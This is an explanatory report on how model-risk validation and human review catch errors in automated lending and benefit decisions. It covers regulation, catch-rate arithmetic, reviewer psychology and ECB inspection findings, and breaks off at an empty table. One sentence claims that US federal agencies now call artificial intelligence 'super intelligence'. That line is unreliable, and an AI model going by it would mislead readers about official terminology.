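# How well model-risk functions and human review control failures of automated decision models

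## The two controls and what they are meant to do

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which patients need urgent attention, who stays in jail before trial and which families a caseworker visits. Each model turns data about a case into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will stop paying. Model risk is the chance that decisions based on a model cause harm, either because its estimate is wrong or because people use a sound estimate for a purpose it does not fit.

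Organisations rely mainly on two controls against failures of automated decision models. A model-risk function is a group of staff whose job is to inventory, validate and monitor models that other people build and use. In human review, a person checks an individual output before or after it takes effect. The model-risk function works on the model, so its corrections apply to every later decision. A reviewer handles one case at a time and may know things about it that the model's inputs leave out.

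### From a scorecard to a refused loan

Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on personal loans. Its analysts collect the records of 200,000 past loans, mark as a default each one that fell 90 days behind within a year, and fit a logistic regression, a standard method for turning weighted inputs into a probability. Real scorecards use many inputs. This one uses two: *d*, the share of monthly income that goes on debt repayments, and *m*, the number of missed payments in the past two years. The analysts arrive at

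log-odds of default = −4.0 + 3.0*d* + 0.7*m*

and convert the result into a probability with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The bank refuses anyone whose *p* is above 8%.

An applicant spends 30% of her income on repayments, and her credit file shows one missed payment. Her log-odds of default are −4.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 = −2.4, which gives a probability of 8.3%, and the bank turns her down. But the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it, her probability of default is 4.3% and she gets the loan. A loan officer who compared the file with her bank statements could find the mistake, but the bank's validators almost certainly could not, because one wrong entry in one application does not change the model's weights or its overall accuracy.

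A different error occurs if the programmer who connects the scorecard to the application system forgets that some employers pay weekly, and the software reads a weekly wage as a monthly one. A man who spends 15% of his income on repayments then appears to spend 65%, and his estimated probability of default rises from 2.8% to 11.4%. A validator who recomputed a sample of scores from the original applications would have a good chance of finding the error. The loan officer is less likely to find it, because her screen shows an applicant with about two thirds of his income committed to debt, and the refusal looks right. Even if she asks for a payslip and corrects this case, the bank will keep refusing other weekly-paid applicants until someone repairs the code.

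The same comparison works for other kinds of failure.

| Failure | In the loan example | Model-risk function | Reviewer of a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | A missed payment sits in the wrong person's file | Can find errors that run through many records; will usually miss an isolated one | Can find an isolated error if documents contradict the file |
| Wrong assumption | Analysts used only loans the bank had granted, and assumed that refused applicants would behave alike | Can test the assumption against other data | Has little to go on, since each file looks consistent |
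| Coding error | Software reads weekly wages as monthly | Can recompute scores independently | Notices only if an input looks odd beside a payslip |
| Drift (the world moves away from the data behind the model) | Interest rates rise and more borrowers default than before | Can compare predicted with actual defaults | Hears of a few defaults, late, and cannot tell them from bad luck |
| Misuse | A branch applies the scorecard to small-business loans | Can compare actual use with the approved purpose | Can recognise a case of the wrong kind, with the right training |
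| Unusual case | The applicant's largest debt ends next month | Can do little for the individual, since the model has no input for the fact | Can weigh the fact and depart from the score |

A check may miss an error that it could have caught. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check identifies and corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer changes. A loan officer who approved everybody would correct every wrongful refusal, but would also lend to everyone the bank had good reason to refuse.

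### Validation, step by step

Model validation means assessing whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. American bank supervisors have written one of the fullest official descriptions of it. Their current text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

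The work depends on an inventory, a record of the models in development or in use, because validators can only check models they know about. The June 2026 draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) lists the contents of such a record: who owns, built, validated and approved the model, its risk tier and intended use, the other models it feeds or draws on, and the main findings of past checks. The scorecard's entry would give its intended use as "personal loans", which would let a validator recognise its use in the small-business branch as misuse. The inventory also helps the bank decide where to focus its effort. In the American scheme, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output, and more material models get more rigorous checks.

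Validators then assess conceptual soundness by reviewing the model's design, which covers the choice of inputs, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developers' tests. For the scorecard, they would ask whether the 200,000 loans include a recession and what justifies leaving out applicants the bank refused. It may be impossible to trace how a more complex model gets from input to output. In that case, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept other methods, such as measuring how strongly each input affects the result or benchmarking the model against a second one.

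Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Back-testing, which sets past predictions against known results, is one form of it. If the scorecard gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% probability of default, the bank should expect about 400 defaults. If the defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, so 620 defaults would be far more than chance explains. In practice, borrowers tend to default together in bad years, which makes the real spread wider. Validators can also split the figures by group. Under the coding error, weekly-paid borrowers who actually spend a tenth of their income on repayments would have a predicted default rate of 6.3% but an actual rate of about 2.4%. A gap that large should prompt someone to check the code.

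A bank doesn't learn whether a loan applicant it refused would have repaid, so its outcome data don't directly show wrongful refusals. It can lend to a small random sample of people below the cut-off, or look up how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but both cost money and the second compares different loans. Outcomes also come late, since a bank that measures default over one year must wait a year for the result. Before launch, validators therefore have to rely on the design review, tests with historical data and recomputation.

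After launch, the bank monitors whether changes in products, customers, data or markets have made the model less reliable. A shift in the mix of applicants may show up months before the resulting defaults. If performance slips, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or add an overlay, which is a correction applied to the model's output. Changing the model can introduce new errors. The RBI draft calls for a written impact assessment before any change, and for the model to be validated and approved again if the change exceeds a threshold. If the weekly-wage error had entered through a software update in the scorecard's second year, these requirements would have been the bank's best chance of catching it early.

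These steps achieve little if the developers can ignore the findings. Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator without the expertise may approve a scorecard because its documentation is long. One whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to overlook problems, and the head of lending can ignore an accurate report from one without standing. The American agencies also acknowledge that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. They accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, in which case it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

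### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly divide this work among three groups, called the three lines of defence. In the RBI draft, the model's owners form the first line, an independent model-risk and validation function the second, and internal audit the third. At the example bank, the first line would be the lending department and the analysts who built its scorecard. The validators would report to someone outside that department, typically the chief risk officer.

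According to the Federal Reserve, an auditor's role is to evaluate whether model-risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the validation. For example, an auditor might discover that the scorecard went live while four of the validators' findings were still open, but would not recompute the applicant's 8.3%. There is disagreement about how far validators need their own department, and the 2026 American text gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to organisational structure.

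Loan officers who review individual refusals usually belong to the first line, since they work for the business that uses the model, which leaves open who checks them. The RBI draft would have lenders periodically examine their human oversight, including overrides and near misses. A stricter method is the seeded test, in which the organisation places a known error among real cases and measures whether reviewers find it. Validators can also use records of reviewers' decisions. If loan officers keep reversing refusals of weekly-paid applicants, the pattern points to the faulty code even though none of the officers has seen it.

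### Three ways to put a person in the process

In the most intensive form of human review, a person must approve every decision before it takes effect. This gives a reviewer a chance to catch every error, but the time for each case shrinks as volume grows. A loan officer with 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is enough to read the model's score but perhaps not to compare it with three months of bank statements.

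Many organisations review selected decisions instead. They need a routing rule to decide which outputs go to a person and how closely that person checks them. A natural rule for the scorecard would send probabilities between 6% and 10% to a loan officer, because these are the close calls, and let the software decide the rest. The officer would see the woman with the stranger's missed payment, at 8.3%, but not the weekly-paid man, because the error raised his probability from 2.8%, below the band, to 11.4%, above it. Routing by the model's own score works poorly for errors that produce a wrong score outside the close-call range.

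Review on appeal is the cheapest of these arrangements, and its advantage is that the applicant brings evidence the bank did not have. It works only if she suspects an error and takes the trouble to object. It also leaves errors in the borrower's favour uncorrected, because hardly anyone appeals against a loan they have received.

Regulators also distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in or stop it. A human on the loop may not check individual outputs.

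In each form of human review, the reviewer can override the model by making a decision that departs from its output. A loan officer, for example, may override either a refusal or an approval. A high number of overrides does not prove that the review is good, because the officer may be wrong. A very low number may mean that the model is accurate, or it may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. An officer shows this bias when she has the applicant's clean bank statements in front of her but still confirms the model's output of "8.3%, refuse".

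### Where the rules stand

Regulators in the United States, India, Britain and the European Union prescribe or recommend steps, staff and powers for these controls. None sets a minimum share of failures that either control must catch.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, the main American guidance on model risk, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also apply to smaller banks with many or complex models. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 covers the example scorecard, which rests on statistical theory, but excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them.

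The interagency guidance on model risk management has weak legal force. The agencies state that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism; the FDIC, in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the joint text still allows action where poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An examiner who finds an unvalidated scorecard must therefore link it to such a violation or practice before acting.

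SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence. If the example bank replaced its scorecard with a language model that read applications and recommended refusals, the guidance would no longer apply, though the agencies would still expect the bank's own risk management to provide suitable controls. The OCC has since addressed such systems in a framework for its examiners, published on 4 November 2026, on artificial intelligence, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure and gives less weight to technical sophistication, so a simple agent with authority to move money may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports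 that the framework's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest risk tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next.

According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), OCC examiners assess human review by asking whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, not just whether a person is present. The OCC's framework also includes a concern that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with a vendor's update or a new prompt. Steptoe notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

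India has gone further in bringing such systems under its model-risk guidance. The RBI issued its final text on 3 December 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* that it asks for human oversight and verification of outputs where AI models generate content or act on their own. Lenders that cannot inspect a vendor's model may validate it from outside, for example by back-testing or by checking whether its outputs are stable. According to Mint, lenders must be able to override or shut down AI models and must guard against staff relying on them blindly. But Mint also reports that the RBI set no implementation date and no uniform standard for human oversight, and that it allows lenders to use models before validation in exceptional circumstances. The draft had reserved approval of high-risk models for the board's risk committee,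 but Kumari writes that the final version gives it to a committee of senior managers.

In Britain the relevant text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, in effect since 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to contain the remaining risk. The accompanying policy statement, *PS6/23* (2023), limits the principles to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. A blog post for the trade body UK Finance reports that Bank of England officers read the principles as covering all models in such a firm. On that reading, they apply to a large bank's loan scorecard if the bank has this permission, but not to the same scorecard at a small lender without it.

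Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must offer review on appeal, letting the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018 ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a lender cannot avoid the article by having someone merely sign off. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article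 to credit agencies, holding in the *SCHUFA* case that a score is itself an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

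## How to calculate what a check catches

Whether a loan officer who reviews a model's outputs leaves fewer wrong decisions than the model alone depends on three rates. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. If the decision is yes or no, every override either corrects a wrong output or spoils a right one, so the share of wrong decisions after review is

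*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e*(1 − *s*) is the share of all decisions that are errors the officer missed, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the share that are errors she created. Review reduces errors only if *f* < *s·e*/(1 − *e*).

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors correct 300 of them. If they also change 10% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they create 950 new errors, and the bank ends up with 1,150 wrong decisions instead of 500. At that catch rate, reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if they change fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

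That assumes a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm. If a missed error does five times as much harm, the break-even rate rises to about 15.8%, and the same reviewers become worth having because they reduce total harm from 2,500 units to 1,950. Whether a review process is worthwhile can therefore depend on a judgement about harm that isn't in the error counts.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when human review is worth its cost. An output should go to a reviewer only if its probability of being correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. If a review costs $10, an error costs $1,000 and 3% of reviewed outputs are still wrong, review is worth its cost for outputs with less than a 96% chance of being correct.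 If an error costs only $100, the cut-off drops to 87%.

### Why accurate models are harder to improve

With a catch rate of 60%, the break-even false override rate is 15% for a model that errs in 20% of cases, 3.2% for one that errs in 5% and 0.6% for one that errs in 1%. The rate falls because a more accurate model gives reviewers fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly change. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same identity and notes that at 95% accuracy even a perfect catch rate cannot make up for a false override rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. In the worked example, lowering the false override rate by one percentage point prevents 95 errors, while raising the catch rate by one point corrects five.

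Reitich also counted both corrections and new errors in an experiment with language models. Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again while shown worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right ones wrong the second time, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got 10 of its 173 right ones wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers lost both changed with the swap, so the difference in starting accuracy explains only part of the difference in results.

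The break-even figures use a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as the model improves, because the remaining errors may be harder to catch. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three language models, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, since the models were checking themselves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises older evidence that human operators notice fewer failures when the automation they monitor is more reliable.

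### Sensitivity and threshold

A loan officer reviewing a model's outputs can lower her false override rate by overriding less often, but she will then catch fewer errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, treats her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones separately from her readiness to override. In this theory, each file leaves her with some level of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which she overrides. Better information can raise *d′*, whereas moving the threshold only trades missed errors against false overrides.

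If suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for correct and incorrect outputs, a 60% catch rate with a 10% false override rate implies a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.53. The table holds sensitivity at that value and varies the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average suspicion for a correct output.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions left |
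|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 60% | 10% | 300 | 950 | 1,150 |
| 2.00 | 32% | 2.3% | 160 | 216 | 556 |
| 2.69 | 12% | 0.4% | 62 | 34 | 472 |

The bottom row shows the best this officer can do if both kinds of error are equally bad. She reads 10,000 files and removes a net 28 wrong decisions. An officer with twice the sensitivity could reduce the total number of wrong decisions to about 200, so telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient achieves much less than giving them better information.

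### People miss more errors when errors are rare

The best threshold rises as errors become rarer, and people do become more reluctant to report what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had observers search cluttered displays for a target. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

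The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half with cancer, in one session and missed 12% of the cancers. The false-alarm rate was higher in that session, at 27% against 20%, though chance could explain this difference. The radiologists also knew in the later session that they were in a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings.

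Most of the change seems to come from the threshold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the pooled figure may be too high. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment where participants were no more likely to miss lesions when they were rare, perhaps because the task was easy.

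People in these studies searched images, while a loan officer mostly reads documents, so the percentages don't carry over directly. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where observers were told after every trial whether they had been right, which rarely happens to someone reviewing loans. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have drifted the other way and begun to count more items as targets. A reviewer who did that would catch more errors but also make more false overrides.

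A reviewer's catch rate depends on attention as well as expectation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the catch rate can change from one case to the next. Reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of errors on an ordinary day than in a training session where half the files contain errors, which is one reason to keep errors rare in seeded tests.

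### Two checks on the same errors

Suppose validation misses 30% of a model's errors and human review misses 40%. If the misses are independent, reviewers also miss 40% of the errors that validation misses, so 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of errors escape both checks. At most, 30% escape both, which happens when reviewers miss every error that validation misses. Out of 500 errors, 60 would escape in the first case and 150 in the second.

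Two checks miss the same errors when they rely on the same information. Suppose one check misses 40% of errors and the other 30%, and a quarter of all errors leave no trace in any document that either check examines, so both miss them. Even if the misses among the remaining errors are independent, 26% of all errors escape both checks, and the second check has added very little. Checks that look at different things can catch far more between them. Suppose half the errors are isolated slips, of which reviewers miss 10% and validators 70%, and half are faults in the code, of which reviewers miss 50% and validators 10%. The average miss rates are still 40% for one check and 30% for the other, with the roles exchanged, but only 6% of errors escape both.

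Other causes come from how people work. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict may defer to it, and two reviewers who have both seen the model's score may both lean towards it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's, and that they work outside the team that builds or runs the model. Some misses are closer to random. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite earlier work in which people looked for a letter T among Ls. Missing a target once tended not to change their odds of missing it again in the same display. A second look helps a great deal with misses of this kind.

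The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects how much a check catches. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students did worse than a single student. A majority vote follows most of its members, so it makes errors more likely when the typical member is wrong more often than right. If any one of three reviewers could raise the alarm, each missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and their misses were independent, all three would miss only 13% of them. But each reviewer who can raise the alarm alone also adds false alarms.

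### Why records mislead

Organisations often report how many outputs their reviewers override. In the worked example, a 5% override rate could come from perfect reviewers who changed exactly the 500 wrong outputs, or from reviewers who picked 500 files at random, correcting about 25 errors and creating about 475. An override rate is more useful alongside a known error rate, because reviewers cannot correct more errors than they make overrides. If they override 1% of outputs from a model that errs in 5%, they catch at most 20% of its errors.

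Comparing accuracy before and after review has a similar weakness, because it shows only the net change. Reitich reworks a published test in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine errors and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right answers wrong. Only a record of each answer before and after revision would show how many answers it corrected and how many it made wrong.

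The bank has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. Researchers call this kind of gap the selective labels problem, and it also affects decisions on bail and hiring. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formally describes the problem as data that contain the true outcome if the decision was yes and a blank if it was no. A similar problem in medicine, verification bias, arises when only patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease get the definitive test.

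Suppose the scorecard refuses 1,000 applicants, loan officers override 100 of the refusals, and 80 of those borrowers repay. If a refusal counts as wrong when the applicant would have repaid, the officers have corrected 80 wrongful refusals, but nobody knows how many remain among the other 900. The catch rate could be anywhere from 8% (80 out of 980), if all 900 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have.

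The bank can't assume that 80% of the 900 would also have repaid, because its officers chose the 100 for reasons, such as reassuring bank statements, that may not appear in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows a range to a single answer only by assuming that the recorded data account for the selection and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) disputes the second assumption, since experts may agree so firmly about some people that their outcomes are never seen. Lending to a random sample of refused applicants would avoid both assumptions.

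### A simulation of food-assistance errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, has unusually good records of its errors. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of recipient households, interview them again and recalculate their benefits. The audits cover only households that receive benefits, so they do not reveal wrongful refusals.

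From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate, the dollars they overpay or underpay as a share of all benefits, is 6% or more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used the audit records to simulate reviews before payment. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the cases and staff search selected parts of the riskiest cases, such as earned income. Each search takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part. In AI-based review, a language model reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies, which staff check in five minutes each. In a combined version, staff check the flags first and then search cases without flags.

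In the simulation, the language model has an 80% chance of flagging an error that is visible in the file, and staff have an 80% chance of correcting it once flagged. The catch rate for these errors is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. For an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from an undisclosed job, the catch rate is zero. All these rates are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6% fall below it under each approach.

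| Assumption | AI-based | Risk-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Staff correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |
| AI can see fewer types of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
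| AI can see more types of error | 27 | 25 | 27 |

AI-based review depends more on which types of error the AI can detect than on how reliably it flags them. When staff correct only 60% of flagged errors, the combined approach reaches fewer jurisdictions than risk-based review, because flagged cases are not searched further in the simulation.

The cost comparison also depends on the assumptions. Under the main assumptions, risk-based review costs about seven times as much as combined review in the median jurisdiction where both reach the target. If ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the ratio falls to 2.8. Combined review stays cheaper in most jurisdictions in every scenario, so the finding that it is cheaper is better supported than any particular estimate of how much cheaper it is.

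Every scenario assumes a false override rate of zero. Mistaken flags take up staff time, but the simulated reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one. In the worked example at the start of this section, the same assumption would cut wrong decisions after review from 1,150 to 200.

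## What inspections and loan data show about banks' validated models

Large banks use default models to decide who gets a loan and, with a supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Lower risk estimates reduce the capital a bank needs, so supervisors inspect these models closely. Researchers can also compare the estimates banks report with later defaults. The rules require banks to validate their own models, so an error found later is usually one that validators missed or failed to get fixed.

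### The ECB's inspections

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, spent more than four years re-examining approved capital models. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors recorded over 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them in the top two of four severity grades.

Most of the investigations concerned credit risk, where models mainly estimate the probability that a borrower defaults and the share of the loan that the bank then loses, known as loss given default. For loans to households and small businesses, 67% of investigations produced at least one severe finding about the probability of default. Among those that examined loss given default, 95% produced a severe finding about it. Loss given default is harder to estimate, partly because recoveries come in slowly. Banks that set a limit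 on how long a recovery can take chose limits from 3 to 15 years, and about a third of banks left unfinished recoveries out of their estimates.

Some findings concerned simple calculation errors. To estimate a long-run default rate, banks are supposed to average the yearly rates, but inspectors found in several investigations that the bank had instead divided all defaults over the period by all borrowers. In the ECB's example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The average of the seven rates is 3.1%, but dividing total defaults by total borrowers gives 2.7%, because this method gives most weight to the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and a lower default rate. A validator could have found this mistake by repeating the calculation.

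Other findings concerned only documentation, such as when a model ranked borrowers well but nobody had written down why the developers chose its inputs. So not all of the 5,800 findings involved wrong estimates. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, though many only with restrictions until the bank had fixed the problems.

### What the 12% increase measures

Capital rules require banks to hold capital equal to a percentage of their risk-weighted assets, which count each loan according to its estimated risk. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €500,000. At the basic international minimum of 8%, the bank must hold €40,000 of capital against it. If a correction raises the risk weight to 56%, risk-weighted assets rise by 12% and the required capital rises to €44,800.

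The ECB estimated that its decisions would raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, across the models it had investigated. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is roughly €22 billion of capital. The median increase for a single investigation was 10% and the mean was 26%, so the increases for some models must have been very large.

The 12% combines the effect of the ECB's temporary restrictions with that of model changes that banks had requested and the ECB approved, so it does not measure how much banks had understated their risk. Some restrictions set a minimum value for an estimate because inspectors did not trust it, though they did not know how far off it was. But the figure leaves out errors in models that some banks repaired or withdrew before the inspectors arrived, and most of the repairs that banks still had to make. Only a quarter of the ECB's binding demands had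 deadlines of less than a year, so it used restrictions to limit the harm in the meantime.

### Findings about the validators themselves

Part of the review covered general model management at 55 banks, where supervisors read documents, sent questionnaires and made short visits. They issued 45 formal findings for breaches of binding rules, and 14 of these concerned internal validation, more than any other topic. Many banks had not set up all the tests they needed, or had no numerical threshold for deciding when a result was bad enough to act on. The gaps affected back-testing and the analysis of staff overrides, among other things. At some banks, the organisational structure did not ensure that validators were independent.

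The 14 findings involved at most 14 of the 55 banks, so at least 41 received no formal finding on validation. But all 55 received milder criticism of some kind, and the inspectors who examined particular models found problems with checking more often.

| Part of the review | Scope | Result on validation or related checks |
|---|---|---|
| General model management | 55 banks | 14 of 45 formal findings and 88 of 639 milder deviations concerned validation |
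| Default probability, households and small businesses | 85 investigations | 75% had a finding on the regular review of estimates; 36% had a severe one |
| Loss given default, households and small businesses | 79 investigations | 81% had a finding on the regular review of estimates; 47% had a severe one |
| Market risk | 31 investigations | 91 findings on validation and internal back-testing |
| Counterparty risk | 8 investigations | All had a finding on validation; five had a severe one |

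The second and third rows do not measure validators alone, because the regular review of estimates overlaps with validators' monitoring but can also involve the staff who run the models. The last row is the most direct evidence. Only eight banks had approved models for counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives or similar trade fails to pay, and the ECB inspected all of them. Every investigation also produced a finding on governance, which includes staffing, documentation and responsibilities.

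Model developers at these banks still ran most of the back-testing. At four of the eight, inspectors judged that validators did not challenge that work enough. Back-tests gave unsatisfactory results at five banks, and some of the inspectors' findings concerned a lack of follow-up. If a bank does not follow up, its model stays wrong even though the test detected the problem, so the error counts as missed.

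### Why these figures are not a catch rate

Inspectors counted the problems that remained after validation, so their counts don't show what share validators had already caught. The average investigation of household and small-business models produced 24 findings. Validators would have caught half of the problems if they had already fixed another 24, or 90% if they had fixed 216.

Comparing inspectors' findings with validators' own records could give an estimate of the share of a model's errors that validators find. If inspectors find 24 errors and the validators had already recorded 12 of them, the validators have found about half of all the model's errors, counting those that neither group reported, provided the two groups search independently. The published totals don't show how many errors both groups found. Even if they did, the estimate would probably be too high, because inspectors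 read validation reports before they start and are likely to look for errors in the areas those reports identify.

The selection of credit models also limits what can be concluded from the inspections. The ECB had too many credit models to inspect them all, so it chose large ones and ones that seemed to perform badly, judging performance partly from banks' own validation and audit work. The credit figures therefore overrepresent large models and suspected poor performers, some of which validators had helped to identify. This does not affect the market and counterparty figures, since the ECB inspected nearly all approved models of those kinds.

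The ECB also notes that some findings arose because national authorities had read the rules differently, or because the rules had lacked detail. About 7% of the findings on household and small-business models did not rest on any binding requirement. This could happen with the discount rate, which a bank must use to convert money recovered years after a default into its value at the date of default. In the ECB's example, the same recoveries give a loss of 69.5% at a discount rate of 5.5% and 66.7% at 2%. European guidelines settled the method but became binding only in 2022, so a validator who had accepted the lower rate some years earlier had not overlooked a breach.

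The ECB thought weak governance generally explained less of the variation between banks' capital figures than modelling choices did, although it could not demonstrate this. That view does not establish how much harm poor validation does, because if every bank's validators overlook the same error, the banks' figures will be wrong without differing from one another.

### German loans before and after approval

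Inspectors judge whether a model follows the rules, but checking its predictions requires default records. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used German loan records from the years after 2007, when banks could first ask to base their capital on their own default models. Banks without permission to do so stayed on the standard approach, which gave most corporate loans a fixed risk weight regardless of the bank's estimate of default.

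To get approval, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. After approval, it had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not fit actual defaults. In Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), an earlier version of the paper, 45 of 1,603 banks had applied for approval. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, over several years. During the transition, they reported default estimates for all their corporate loans, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected their capital.

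The 2015 version compares the two groups of loans at these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Portfolios awaiting approval | Approved portfolios |
|---|---|---|
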